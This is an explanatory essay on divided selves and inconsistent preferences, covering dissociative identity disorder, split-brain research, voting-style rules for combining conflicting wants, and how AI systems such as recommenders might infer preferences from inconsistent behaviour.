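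The third test is harder. A patient's terror in the identity of a six-year-old matters morally, whatever caused it. If the frightened child and the calm adult an hour later are one subject, the terror is the patient's and counts once. If they are two subjects, the adult's relief can't compensate the child. The memory experiments are evidence for one subject but don't prove it, since two people who shared memories would still be two people.

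### An alter who objects to treatment

Many bioethicists think that psychological capacities such as self-awareness are enough to give a being full moral status. If alters have those capacities, a therapy that ends an alter, by merging it with others or removing it, might sometimes be seriously wrong. An alter who didn't want to disappear could then refuse on her own behalf, and her refusal could block treatment that everyone else in the same body wanted.

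One reply is that merging isn't much like death, because memories and aims survive it, as they would if a person divided in one of Parfit's thought experiments. This reply works better for an alter whose projects continue than for one whose wishes the merged person rejects.

If there is only one person, the objection is her own, so the therapist still has to take it seriously. Suppose she agrees to integration on Monday as Anna and refuses on Thursday as Beth. She can withdraw from psychotherapy whenever she likes, and she hasn't signed a Ulysses contract, so the therapist shouldn't treat Monday's consent as binding. If the disagreement continues, on the single-person view she can eventually weigh her reluctance and go ahead, as a nervous patient might with surgery. But if Beth is a separate person with full moral status, Anna can't make that decision for her.

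ISSTD takes the single-person view in theory, but in practice it tells therapists to help the identities negotiate agreements. Therapists shouldn't "play favorites" among identities or tell patients to get rid of any. For instance, an angry identity might agree to stop acting destructively if another acknowledges some of its feelings. Every identity has to accept the rules about safety, and the whole person remains responsible for what any of them does. The society prefers complete fusion but accepts a cooperative arrangement when a patient can't achieve fusion or doesn't want it. In the studies it cites, only 17 to 33 percent of patients reached full integration.

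Roepke and colleagues worry that some techniques strengthen the patient's belief that she is several people. They would acknowledge her experience without developing the identities further, and treat PTSD or other accompanying disorders. One newer therapy ends with a farewell ritual, in which the patient thanks each identity she is parting with and pictures waving it goodbye. Therapists who follow the ISSTD's approach of negotiating with identities might find this alarming, but the patient chooses which identities go.

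Nobody has good evidence about which approach is best. Bachrach and Huntjens report that in the largest study of the traditional therapy, which followed 226 patients for 30 months, dissociative symptoms improved only slightly. The newer treatments have produced much larger improvements, but only in studies with one to ten patients and no control group. In one of these, five patients learned to manage their emotions without any attempt to merge their identities. Six months later, none met the criteria for DID. They still experienced different states, but now regarded them as aspects of themselves. If alters were separate people, it would be odd for a change in the patient's beliefs about them to make them stop being separate.

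### Crimes by one alter

Courts have disagreed about whether a defendant is responsible for what an alter did. MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder* lists several American rulings. In *State v. Milligan* (1978), the court found that a man charged with rape wasn't culpable because he lacked an integrated personality. In *State v. Grimsley* (1982), a defendant charged with drunk driving said that the primary personality had no control over the alter. The court held that it didn't matter which personality had been in control or what state of consciousness the defendant had been in.

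The legal scholar Elyn Saks argues in *Jekyll on Trial* (1997) that people with dissociative identity disorder usually shouldn't be held criminally responsible. If alters are people, or enough like people, prison punishes the innocent ones along with the guilty one. If they are parts of one person, that person may be too divided to be responsible. Saks makes an exception where all the alters knew about the crime and went along with it.

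Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke, in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, acknowledge that the traditional legal tests don't address anything like this disorder, but they would presume that defendants with it are responsible unless they were legally insane at the time, usually because of a delusion. Matthews (2003), in *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID*, discusses whether the individual in the dock is the one who committed the offence, an issue that comes before insanity.

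The memory experiments weaken Saks's point about innocent alters, so the presumption of responsibility seems the better starting point. Its critics fear that it would lead to many unjust convictions. The experiments don't rule this out, because a defendant may know what she did in another state and still have been unable, in that state, to draw on the values that would normally have stopped her.

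### Cutting the brain in two

Unlike DID, a split brain results from surgery. Some people with severe epilepsy have had a callosotomy, which cuts the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres, and can keep seizures from spreading. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing such patients. Each hemisphere processes what appears on the opposite side of the point where the eyes are looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually controls speech. When the word "spoon" was flashed on the left, a patient would say he had seen nothing, but he could find a spoon by touch with his left hand. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere was separately conscious.

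Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux later showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. His right hand then chose a chicken from a set of pictures, and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere had seen only the claw, so it seems to have made up a reason for the left hand's choice. Gazzaniga called this explaining process the interpreter. Like the people in the choice-blindness experiments, P.S. didn't know he was guessing.

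A patient's hands occasionally conflict. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. They regard the hand as misbehaving and don't report another personality the way someone with DID might.

### One consciousness or two

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged Sperry's conclusion in 2017. Their two patients could report whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and roughly where, by speaking or with either hand. If each hemisphere had been conscious only of its own half of the visual field, the patients should have been unable to report objects on the left by speaking or with the right hand. But they couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues inferred that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness.

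Gazzaniga and his colleagues replied that one hemisphere can give the other hints by moving the eyes or tensing a muscle, and that each has some control over the hand on its own side. Others pointed to deeper brain connections that the surgeon leaves intact. Pinto's group answered that such hints couldn't explain how well the patients had done. *Split-Brain*, a joint review of the dispute, concludes that the evidence can't yet determine whether these patients have one consciousness or two, and suggests that the answer may lie in between.

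A more recent study by Pinto's group, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that a patient no longer combined information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately. He was unaware that the automatic process had failed. The researchers take this as further support for a single conscious mind with divided automatic processes. It could also mean that the two halves of the brain coordinate well when they have enough time, and evidence from one patient isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

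### Two views, one set of wants?

Even if each hemisphere has its own conscious view, it doesn't follow that each has its own preferences. Suppose the smoker had undergone this operation, and a picture of a cigarette appeared on her left. Her left hand might reach for the packet while she said she had no idea why. Her hemispheres would have seen different things, but she might have reached for the packet just as readily if the picture had appeared on her right, because both hemispheres share the same past and body, and nicotine reaches both.

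The best evidence for separate preferences comes from P.S., whose right hemisphere could spell out answers with letter tiles. When asked what job he wanted, he said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman, but his left hand spelled out "automobile race". That looks like a disagreement about a lasting aim, which the first of the three tests requires. But few split-brain patients have enough language in the right hemisphere to answer such a question, and many undivided people would name a different dream job if asked a second time.

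To show that a split-brain patient has two sets of preferences, researchers would have to offer both hemispheres the same options, with the same information, and find the same disagreement week after week. They would also need to test whether either hemisphere kept working towards its own choice when the other interfered. The case of a patient whose hand reaches for a shirt they didn't mean to pick comes closest, but a hand can reach for something once without any plan behind it.

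## Ways of combining several selves into one verdict

A split-brain patient whose hands reach for different shirts still has to choose one. Anyone with conflicting wants has the same practical problem, whether or not the wants belong to separate selves. An aggregation rule turns several rankings into one ranking or choice. Economists and philosophers have proposed quite a few of these rules for use within a person, and borrowed most of them from the theory of voting and public policy.

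### A dieter's vote

A dieter can have cake, fruit or nothing for dessert. She likes the taste of cake best and fruit second. Fruit is best for her health, and skipping dessert is healthier than cake. She has also vowed to skip dessert, and feels that if she breaks the vow, it should at least be for cake.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | cake | fruit | nothing |
| Health | fruit | nothing | cake |
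| Vow | nothing | cake | fruit |

Suppose each row gets one vote. Cake beats fruit, fruit beats having nothing, and having nothing beats cake, each by two votes to one. Majority rule gives her a cycle, like the stamp collector's, although each row is consistent on its own. If she votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't escape this kind of trouble. With at least three options and two or more voters, no rule meets all of these conditions:

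- **Any rankings allowed.** Whatever complete and transitive rankings the voters have, the rule produces one that is also complete and transitive.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the result ranks X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

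The proof starts from the fact that all the voters together can always get their way. Arrow's other conditions imply that any group of two or more voters with this power contains a smaller group that also has it. Repeating the step eventually leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker in a 1986 chapter of Elster's *The Multiple Self*. The chapter's title refers to Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. The proof doesn't require the voters to be people, but some of the theorem's conditions are less compelling when the voters are selves within one person.

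A political dictator wrongs the other citizens, but a dieter who always puts health first wrongs nobody if taste, health and the vow are merely things she cares about, though she might lead a rather joyless life. She also may not need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. If her vow had ranked fruit above cake, fruit would have beaten both alternatives in a majority vote. More generally, majority voting doesn't cycle if the options can be arranged in a line, here from lightest to richest, so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side.

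Independence is the most disputed condition. Many economists, including Pearce (2021) in *Individual and Social Welfare*, think Arrow should not have imposed it on ethical methods of combining preferences. Without it, the dieter could give an option two points for each first place and one for each second, but cake, fruit and nothing would then tie at three points each.

### Comparing strength of preference

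The rankings leave out how much each consideration matters to her. As *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* explains, Arrow's framework avoids any judgement about how one person's utility compares with another's. If the dieter can make such comparisons among her own wants, she can add them up:

| | Cake | Fruit | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Health | 0 | 5 | 4 |
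| Vow | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Fruit now wins. If the vow mattered three times as much to her, she would go without, by 13 to 9 and 9.

Selves that share a brain seem easier to compare than strangers. The dieter can remember both how good the cake was last week and how annoyed she felt afterwards. Kable and Glimcher's evidence for a single valuation system supports this, though if that system tracks wanting, it may be a poor guide to what matters. But Schelling couldn't weigh Ahab's hour of agony against the rest of his life, even though both belonged to Ahab. The dieter can probably compare her own wants better than she can compare two people's, but she still has to judge how important each one is.

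### Committees that need unanimous consent

Another approach is to change nothing unless every self agrees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate this with two friends sharing a pizza, who could equally be two parts of one diner. They value the toppings as follows:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

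If they have mushroom, they will both accept pepperoni, but John will veto anchovy. If they have anchovy, they will keep it, because David would veto both of the others, though John would accept either. So the topping they end up with depends on the one they start with. Nobody can exploit them by leading them through a cycle of trades, since every trade they accept makes them both better off.

The pair's lack of a preference between anchovy and either mushroom or pepperoni is not indifference. If it were, all three would be equally good, but both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

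Wentworth argued in 2019 that a person might work like a committee that decides unanimously. Any finite set of preferences without cycles, no matter how many pairs of options it leaves unranked, matches the unanimous verdicts of some committee whose members each have a utility function. The number of members in the smallest such committee is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is one for a complete ranking and two for the pizza example.

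Unanimity has some appeal as a description of how people behave. Someone with one part that values a mug at three dollars and another that values it at seven would neither buy nor sell it for five, much as real buyers and owners often refuse to. But the number of parts a person has can't be inferred from the order dimension. The dieter's three rankings agree about nothing, so under a unanimity rule she would keep whatever was already on her plate, and so would someone with just two selves whose rankings were exactly opposite.

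In their 2023 essay, Wentworth and Lorell withdraw the claim that such a committee has no reason to change. Before any offers arrive, John could agree that he will sometimes let a mushroom pizza become anchovy, and David that he will sometimes let anchovy become pepperoni. They use a random draw to decide when each must give way, and set the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. If the deal shifts ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them gains 0.1 units on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees have a reason to keep making such deals until they behave like one agent with a single utility function.

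They present this as a sketch. It assumes, for instance, that both friends expect the same offers. It doesn't help the dieter, because her selves never all prefer one dessert to another, so they have no shared gain to bargain over. And the smoker's breakfast self can't hold her nine o'clock self to a contract without the friend's help.

### What she never refuses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge a person's welfare from her choices without deciding why she makes them. They call X *unambiguously chosen* over Y if she never chooses Y when X is available. An economist applying this test may exclude choices that aren't good evidence about her welfare. For example, when American visitors to London look the wrong way before stepping into the road, their choice doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car.

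This relation can't form a cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the dieter could never choose any of the three when all were on offer, but she has to choose one. Suppose she follows the majority whenever she has two options, and takes fruit when she has all three. Then fruit is unambiguously chosen over eating nothing, and eating nothing over cake. Fruit and cake remain unranked, because she has chosen each with the other available. Fruit is the only option that neither of the others beats.

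The smoker refuses cigarettes at breakfast and demands them at nine, so she unambiguously chooses neither smoking nor abstaining. Some people would exclude the nine o'clock choice because temptation distorts it. Others would exclude the breakfast choice because she can't properly appreciate a cigarette that far in advance. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle this dispute.

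Another cautious standard is Pareto improvement across time-slice selves, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes at least one self better off and none worse off. Bernheim and Rangel prove that a strict version, which requires every self to gain, gives the same verdicts as unambiguous choice in some settings. The proof requires each self to have a consistent ranking and be able to choose from every set of options. In those settings, an economist could use the Pareto standard without believing in multiple selves. But the proof doesn't cover present bias, because a later self can't choose what an earlier self consumes.

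Unambiguous choice is an extremely demanding test for a beta-delta discounter. A later reward has to be worth more than the earlier one even when the penalty β applies for each day of waiting instead of once. With the earlier values of 0.5 for β and 0.99 for δ, 100 units on day 12 would be worth only about 0.02 on day 0 discounted this way, while 60 units on day 10 have an ordinary present value of 27. The criterion therefore doesn't rule out the smaller reward, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that it may be useful only over short periods.

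### The first self as judge

Many economists avoid being left without a verdict by letting the first self decide. Rasmusen's *Internalities and Paternalism* (2012) calls this the precommitment criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the first self would have committed to it. A related method keeps the person's ordinary discounting but removes her present bias by setting β to 1. Under either method, the smoker's friend would keep the packet.

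Rasmusen thinks distance from temptation makes for good judgement about whether to take up smoking. But someone might commit today to climbing Everest without oxygen next year, just to boast about it at a party tonight. The earlier self would enjoy the boasting while a later self took the risk. It is also not obvious who the first self is, because tomorrow there will be a new present self with new plans.

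Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, offer a better defence of the first self. They ask when every later self would also prefer the first self's plan to having no plan. In one example, a tree bears a fruit each day except the last. A woman can eat it unripe that day, for 5 units of pleasure, or ripe the next day, for 10. On any day, she values all later pleasures at 0.4 of their full amount. Before the tree bears fruit, she wants to wait for every fruit to ripen, but without commitment she will always eat them unripe.

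If there are only two days, the plan makes her day 1 self worse off, because she values a ripe fruit tomorrow at 4 and an unripe one now at 5. With three days, the plan gives her two ripe fruits later, worth 8. Without it, she gets an unripe fruit now and another tomorrow, worth 5 + 2 = 7. Her day 1 self therefore prefers the plan, even though she gives up today's fruit, because it also makes her later selves wait, and those later selves prefer it too.

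The required number of days depends on how impatient she is. If she values later pleasures at only 0.1, the fruit example needs at least 11 days. In another example, about making a cake last, Caliendo and Findley found thresholds between 4 and 9 for the range of discounting they tested. The result assumes that each self cares about the others. If each cared only about its own day, the day 1 self would lose from the plan however long the tree lived.

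The arithmetic is similar to that of Ainslie's bundling. When only tonight's cigarette is considered, the smoker's preference at nine o'clock conflicts with her preference at breakfast. Over hundreds of evenings, however, she may prefer even at nine that her friend always keep the packet rather than never keep it, though she would most like him to start tomorrow.

### Paying the losing self

Economists who evaluate policies often accept a change that harms some people if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Rasmusen applies this test to selves. In his model, smoking gives a person 1 unit of pleasure now and costs her α units later. The later self would pay up to α to prevent it. At an interest rate of r over the whole period, that payment is worth α/(1 + r) today, so it covers the lost pleasure if

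α > 1 + r

If the harm comes forty years later and interest is 3 percent a year, 1 + r is about 3.3. A ban on smoking passes the test if the harm is more than 3.3 times the pleasure. Present bias doesn't affect this threshold, so a ban could pass even for someone with consistent preferences.

The test has some odd features. It requires the later self to have enough money to pay, so a woman who will be poor at seventy may get less protection for her lungs. Rasmusen also assumes that she can't borrow. Otherwise, in his model, her earliest self would borrow against all her future income and spend it, leaving her later selves with nothing to offer.

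More fundamentally, nobody actually pays the self who goes without. Rasmusen suggests that this matters less within a life than between people, because the gains and losses go to the same individual. That is a good reply if the woman is one preference-holder, but then the payment between selves is only a way of asking whether smoking is worth it to her. If the selves are separate, the one who goes without has a complaint, just as another person would.

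### Weights and opportunities

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) replaces vetoes and payments with a weighted average. If uᵢ(x) is the value of option x to self i, and wᵢ is that self's weight, the person should choose the option with the highest total of

w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Past selves get a weight partly because the present self may be benefiting from their sacrifices. Suppose that, compared with abstaining, a cigarette tonight is worth −2 to the smoker's breakfast self, +5 to her nine o'clock self and −1 to her seventy-year-old self. With equal weights the total is +2, so she should smoke. If the breakfast self and the seventy-year-old self each count double, the total is −1, so she shouldn't. Pettigrew's method can handle almost any conflict if someone can put the selves' values on one scale and choose the weights. Parfit's idea that concern may fade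 with psychological connectedness could help set the weight of a distant self, but it would hardly help with the breakfast and nine o'clock selves.

The economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, would not combine preferences at all. In 2004 he proposed that economists judge a person's situation by her opportunities, so that she is better off with a larger set of options, whatever she turns out to want from it. He thinks of her as a continuing person who takes responsibility for all her choices, including inconsistent ones, so on his view the friend should return the packet.

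Sugden's proposal avoids deciding which self is right. It suits someone like Joe, who takes whichever dessert is in front of him and doesn't mind, but it suits the smoker less well, because in Gul and Pesendorfer's model an extra option can make her evening worse. Sugden could answer that people seldom want their options restricted, and the gym experiment gives him some support, but the smoker did ask for a restriction.

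### How many selves?

All of these rules except Bernheim and Rangel's and Sugden's require a list of selves, and behaviour alone is a poor guide to which selves belong on it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler point out that any pattern of choices can be explained by giving a person a separate ranking for each set of options she faces. They suggest looking for the smallest number of rankings that fits the choices, because the explanation means less as that number grows.

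Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even a theory specifying exactly how the selves' preferences combine into decisions typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited.

Ambrus and Rozen measure a person's irrationality by counting how often her choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. A diner who switches from salad to a burger when a sundae is added to the menu violates it once. The number of selves that is sure to be enough to account for her choices rises in proportion to the number of violations. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), an earlier version of the work, found that for one class of combining rules, five selves per violation are nearly always enough.

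A person's choices can contradict a model with only two selves, such as the dual-self models of self-control, but not one in which a therapist or economist can add another self after each surprising choice. Evidence other than those choices, such as separate interviews by two therapists, could also limit the number of selves.

The verdict also depends on how the selves are listed. If the dieter counts health twice, once for her teeth and once for her weight, fruit ties with cake and beats eating nothing by three to one, while eating nothing beats cake by three to one. The cycle disappears and fruit wins, though she cares about the same things as before.

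### The smoker under each rule

These are the instructions that the friend would get at nine o'clock, when he has the packet and she wants it back:

| Rule | What he should do | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of craving, health and promise | Keep it, by two to one | Which considerations have a vote |
| Unanimity | Keep it | The fact that he already has it |
| Unambiguous choice | No answer | Whether to exclude one of her requests |
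| Pareto improvement across selves | No answer for one evening, but possibly keep it every evening | How many evenings he is deciding about |
| First or long-run self | Keep it | Whether present bias is an error |
| Compensation | Keep it if the later harm exceeds 1 + r times the pleasure | Interest rates and her later income |
| Weighted average | Return it with equal weights, or keep it if breakfast and old age count double | The weights |
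| Opportunity | Return it | Whether more options are always better |

The woman is the same in every row, so the answers can't differ because of facts about her. To choose a rule, the friend has to answer moral questions, such as whether an hour's craving should be able to block a plan for a lifetime, or whether pleasure now can make up for illness later. Deciding which selves to include is also a moral question, because giving a self a vote gives it a claim. The woman at seventy can't speak for herself yet, but she will be able to suffer. The craving is insistent but doesn't seem to have any interests apart from the smoker's, so it would be strange to give it a veto and leave out the old woman.

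Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, objects to weighing selves against one another at all. He argues that economists who treat selves as the units that matter overlook the person, and that only a person can have autonomy. He thinks selves may have preferences but only persons have values. In his view, interfering with someone's choices is acceptable only under a rule that she could reasonably consent to, knowing that it might sometimes override her preferences.

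This suggests that the friend should ask the smoker which rule to follow. If he asks on a quiet afternoon, when abstaining seems easy, she will probably choose one that favours her breakfast self. He could ask again during a craving. If she gave the same answer, he would have good reason to act on it, but if not, he would still have to choose between the two answers himself.

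## What an AI can infer from inconsistent behaviour

The smoker's friend can at least ask her which rule she would like him to follow, but many AI systems have only a record of what people did. A video site, for example, has to choose what to show a woman next based on which clips she watched and for how long.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and the computer searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the computer starts with the behaviour and searches for rewards that would explain it.

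### From choices to rewards

The observer needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when more is at stake:

probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × value of the option)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and is unrelated to the β of present bias. Suppose β is 1 and a woman smokes on 73 percent of evenings. The odds of her smoking are then about 2.7 to 1, which is e¹, so smoking must be worth one unit more to her than abstaining.

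The formula treats her evenings without a cigarette as random slips. If she smoked every evening and regretted it every time, it would assign her an extremely strong preference for smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use a similar smoker in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to show that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values.

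### The café and the doughnut shop

Their remedy was to have the computer calculate how well each of many kinds of agent would explain the behaviour. The agents differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, and whether they are naive or sophisticated about their future choices.

In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The program infers that she is either very erratic or a naive hyperbolic discounter who values the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist when she is close to the shop. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

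The program can infer a preference for the option that someone chose less often. Given an agent who ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long way to the café on a third, it put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 percent. A program that ignored inconsistency over time inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues put the same question to 50 people, and 54 percent said she preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 points, opinion may have been evenly split. People mentioned temptation more often when they knew the agent had chosen the café before. Without that background, they more often suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop or liked the other one better.

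Evans and colleagues define an agent's preferences by the value she gives each option before discounting. Economists make the same choice when they remove present bias by setting its β to 1. Given Evans and colleagues' model, Alice's route is evidence that the café has the higher undiscounted value, but it can't be evidence that the undiscounted value is the one that counts.

### Three explanations of the smoker

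Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They separate a person's reward, R, from her planner, p, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Here are three that fit a woman who gives her cigarettes away at breakfast and demands them at nine:

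| Planner | Reward | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | Her health matters more to her than smoking | Take the packet and keep it |
| Perfectly rational | She likes giving the packet away in the morning and smoking at night | Take the packet and return it |
| Perfectly anti-rational, always doing what she least wants | She dislikes giving the packet away and dislikes smoking at night | Refuse to take it, and discourage her from smoking |

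The third explanation is absurd, but watching her for longer won't refute it. Whatever she does next, an observer can say that she wanted to do it, or that she wanted the opposite and her planner reversed it.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. The anti-rational explanation is the rational one with two signs reversed, so it is hardly more complicated. The present-biased explanation, which most people would believe, needs a discount curve as well as a set of values, so it may be the most complicated of the three. Mindermann and Armstrong show that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't separate the true explanation from others that would badly mislead a helper.

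The three explanations of the smoker make the same predictions but imply different actions, so a helper can't use them interchangeably. In physics, by contrast, people can use either of two theories that make exactly the same predictions, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs some "normative" assumptions that observation alone can't provide. People make such assumptions all the time. When the smoker says she regrets last night's cigarette, her friend assumes that she is sincere and that regret is usually a sign of a mistake. Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the need for assumptions, since an anti-rational woman might say the same words and mean the reverse. But it is very reasonable to assume that people's statements about what they want are usually informative, and an AI that assumed this could dismiss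 the third explanation at once. It would have more trouble choosing between the first two, because the smoker is sincere both at breakfast and at nine.

### When the observer knows the discount curve

The observer might do better if it already knew how the person planned. Skalse and Abate (2025) consider this case in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They use "identifiability" to mean whether behaviour is enough to single out the rewards behind it.

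In one example, a woman is deciding whether to join a gym. The value to her of joining is −1, of exercising one step later −16, and of the benefits a step after that 30. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step. At the front desk, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she likes the plan. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. If she is naive, she doesn't foresee this change, so she joins and then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated agent would foresee it and not join. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" agent, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

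Now compare the naive woman with another naive woman who has the same discount curve but different tastes. The second woman enjoys joining things, so at the desk, joining is worth 1 to her. She finds exercise unpleasant and gets no benefits from it, so once she has joined, exercising is worth −1. Both values are the same as the first woman's, so the two will behave alike and even slip equally often. But without discounting, the first woman's best plan is to exercise, for a total of 13, while the second woman's is to join and go home. An assistant meant to help people follow their patient preferences should encourage the first woman to exercise and leave the second alone, but it couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

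Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever the true rewards are, other rewards would produce the same behaviour but call for different behaviour under a different discount function. This holds in nearly every setting where a series of choices must eventually end, unless the two discount functions treat the first step of delay alike. Even unlimited data of the same kind can't remove the ambiguity.

Observing a person in several environments can rule out some explanations. For example, if someone offered both women a membership at a gym too far away to use, only the second would take it. Choices about commitment could also help, but many of the gym-goers in Carrera and colleagues' study accepted opposite contracts, so an AI couldn't take such choices at face value.

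### Choices with no preference behind them

All these methods assume that the person had a preference for the observer to find. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona, and the booking would look the same in any of three cases. He may already have preferred Lisbon. He may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. Or the two cities may be incommensurable for him, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either, and he just picked one.

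A traveller can have no preference between Barcelona and another destination without being indifferent. If he were indifferent, a free dinner in Barcelona would settle the choice, but it might not. An AI could test for this by varying its offers. But a traveller who is merely unsure what he would enjoy might also ignore the dinner, so Wang is right that choices alone can't clearly separate the two cases. Asking people directly would be hard too, since few of them distinguish "I can't compare these" from "I don't mind."

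A system that gives every option a single score will always find a winner or a tie. Wang suggests giving it several scoring rules instead, each with slightly different weights for, say, cost and architecture. If Lisbon scores highest under every rule, the system treats Lisbon as preferred, and if the rules produce different winners, it treats the choice as hard. This works like the unanimous committee that Wentworth proposed as a model of a person. The method would at least stop an assistant from inferring a firm preference from an arbitrary choice, although somebody still has to decide which weights to allow.

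### A user with two systems

Many commercial systems avoid these problems by treating the time people spend on something as a sign that they value it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues, models what can go wrong. In the model, a platform tries to make its users happy but can measure only their engagement, and the users have inconsistent preferences. An impulsive "system 1" can keep someone scrolling after her reflective "system 2" would have stopped.

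A simple case shows why engagement is misleading. Suppose a woman opens an app and gets news of her friends worth 10 units to her, but loses 1 unit in wasted time for each post she then scrolls through. If she usually scrolls through five posts, a visit is worth 5. The company makes the posts harder to leave, and she now scrolls through nine. Engagement has risen by 80 percent, but a visit is worth only 1. After another such change, she scrolls through eleven, a visit is worth −1, and she deletes the app. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* describes the same pattern, in which engagement rises steadily until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

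More engagement can be good for users. If the company had raised it by showing her more useful posts, she could have gained as well. The company can't tell from the minutes she spends whether its change helped her.

### Steering the algorithm

A user who understands this could try to teach the algorithm what she wants. Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In his model, the user's system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and her system 1 then determines how long she stays with it. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold her attention longest over the session.

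One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that the singer would hold her for 10 steps on average and calm music for 4. If she always accepts both, the algorithm will play the singer. If she accepts the singer only a fraction f of the time, each such recommendation yields 10f steps on average, so it is worth less to the algorithm than calm music only if

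10f < 4

She must therefore accept the singer less than 40 percent of the time. Even that may not be enough, because the algorithm doesn't know at first what sort of listener she is. If most other users are happy to hear the singer, she has to refuse more often, and if there are enough of them, occasional refusals won't change what the algorithm plays first.

In that case, she has to turn the singer down completely until the algorithm switches. Suppose that calm music is worth 5 to her each time and the singer 4. Refusing costs her 4 now and gains her 1 on every later occasion. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

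critical horizon = value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer) = 5 / (5 − 4) = 5 steps

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight she gives a reward one step later. If she looks less than five steps ahead, she will keep accepting the singer, and the algorithm will get no signal to change. If the singer were worth 4.5 to her, that threshold would rise from five steps to ten. Steering is therefore hardest for a user to justify when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one she wants.

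Steering is easier if the listener can send a signal that takes a little effort. Suppose the app has a "not now" button that takes her 0.1 units of effort to press. People who really want the singer have no reason to press it, so the algorithm can infer from a press what kind of listener she is, without her having to refuse every song. She can accept the singer just under 40 percent of the time, press the button whenever the singer comes up, and get about 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 units instead of nothing while the algorithm adjusts. The critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

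The model assumes that the user's system 2 knows exactly what each kind of music is worth to her and can commit to a strategy. These are generous assumptions, since Ainslie's drinker struggles to keep to a rule for a single Saturday. The model also counts only the rewards that system 2 cares about. That seems fair to the woman at her desk, but it is one of the assumptions that an AI can't infer from her listening history.

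### What people click and what they say they want

Some evidence suggests that real feeds have this problem. Smitha Milli and her colleagues compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with posts in chronological order, and asked users about both. The algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also have shown users fewer posts from people they disagreed with.

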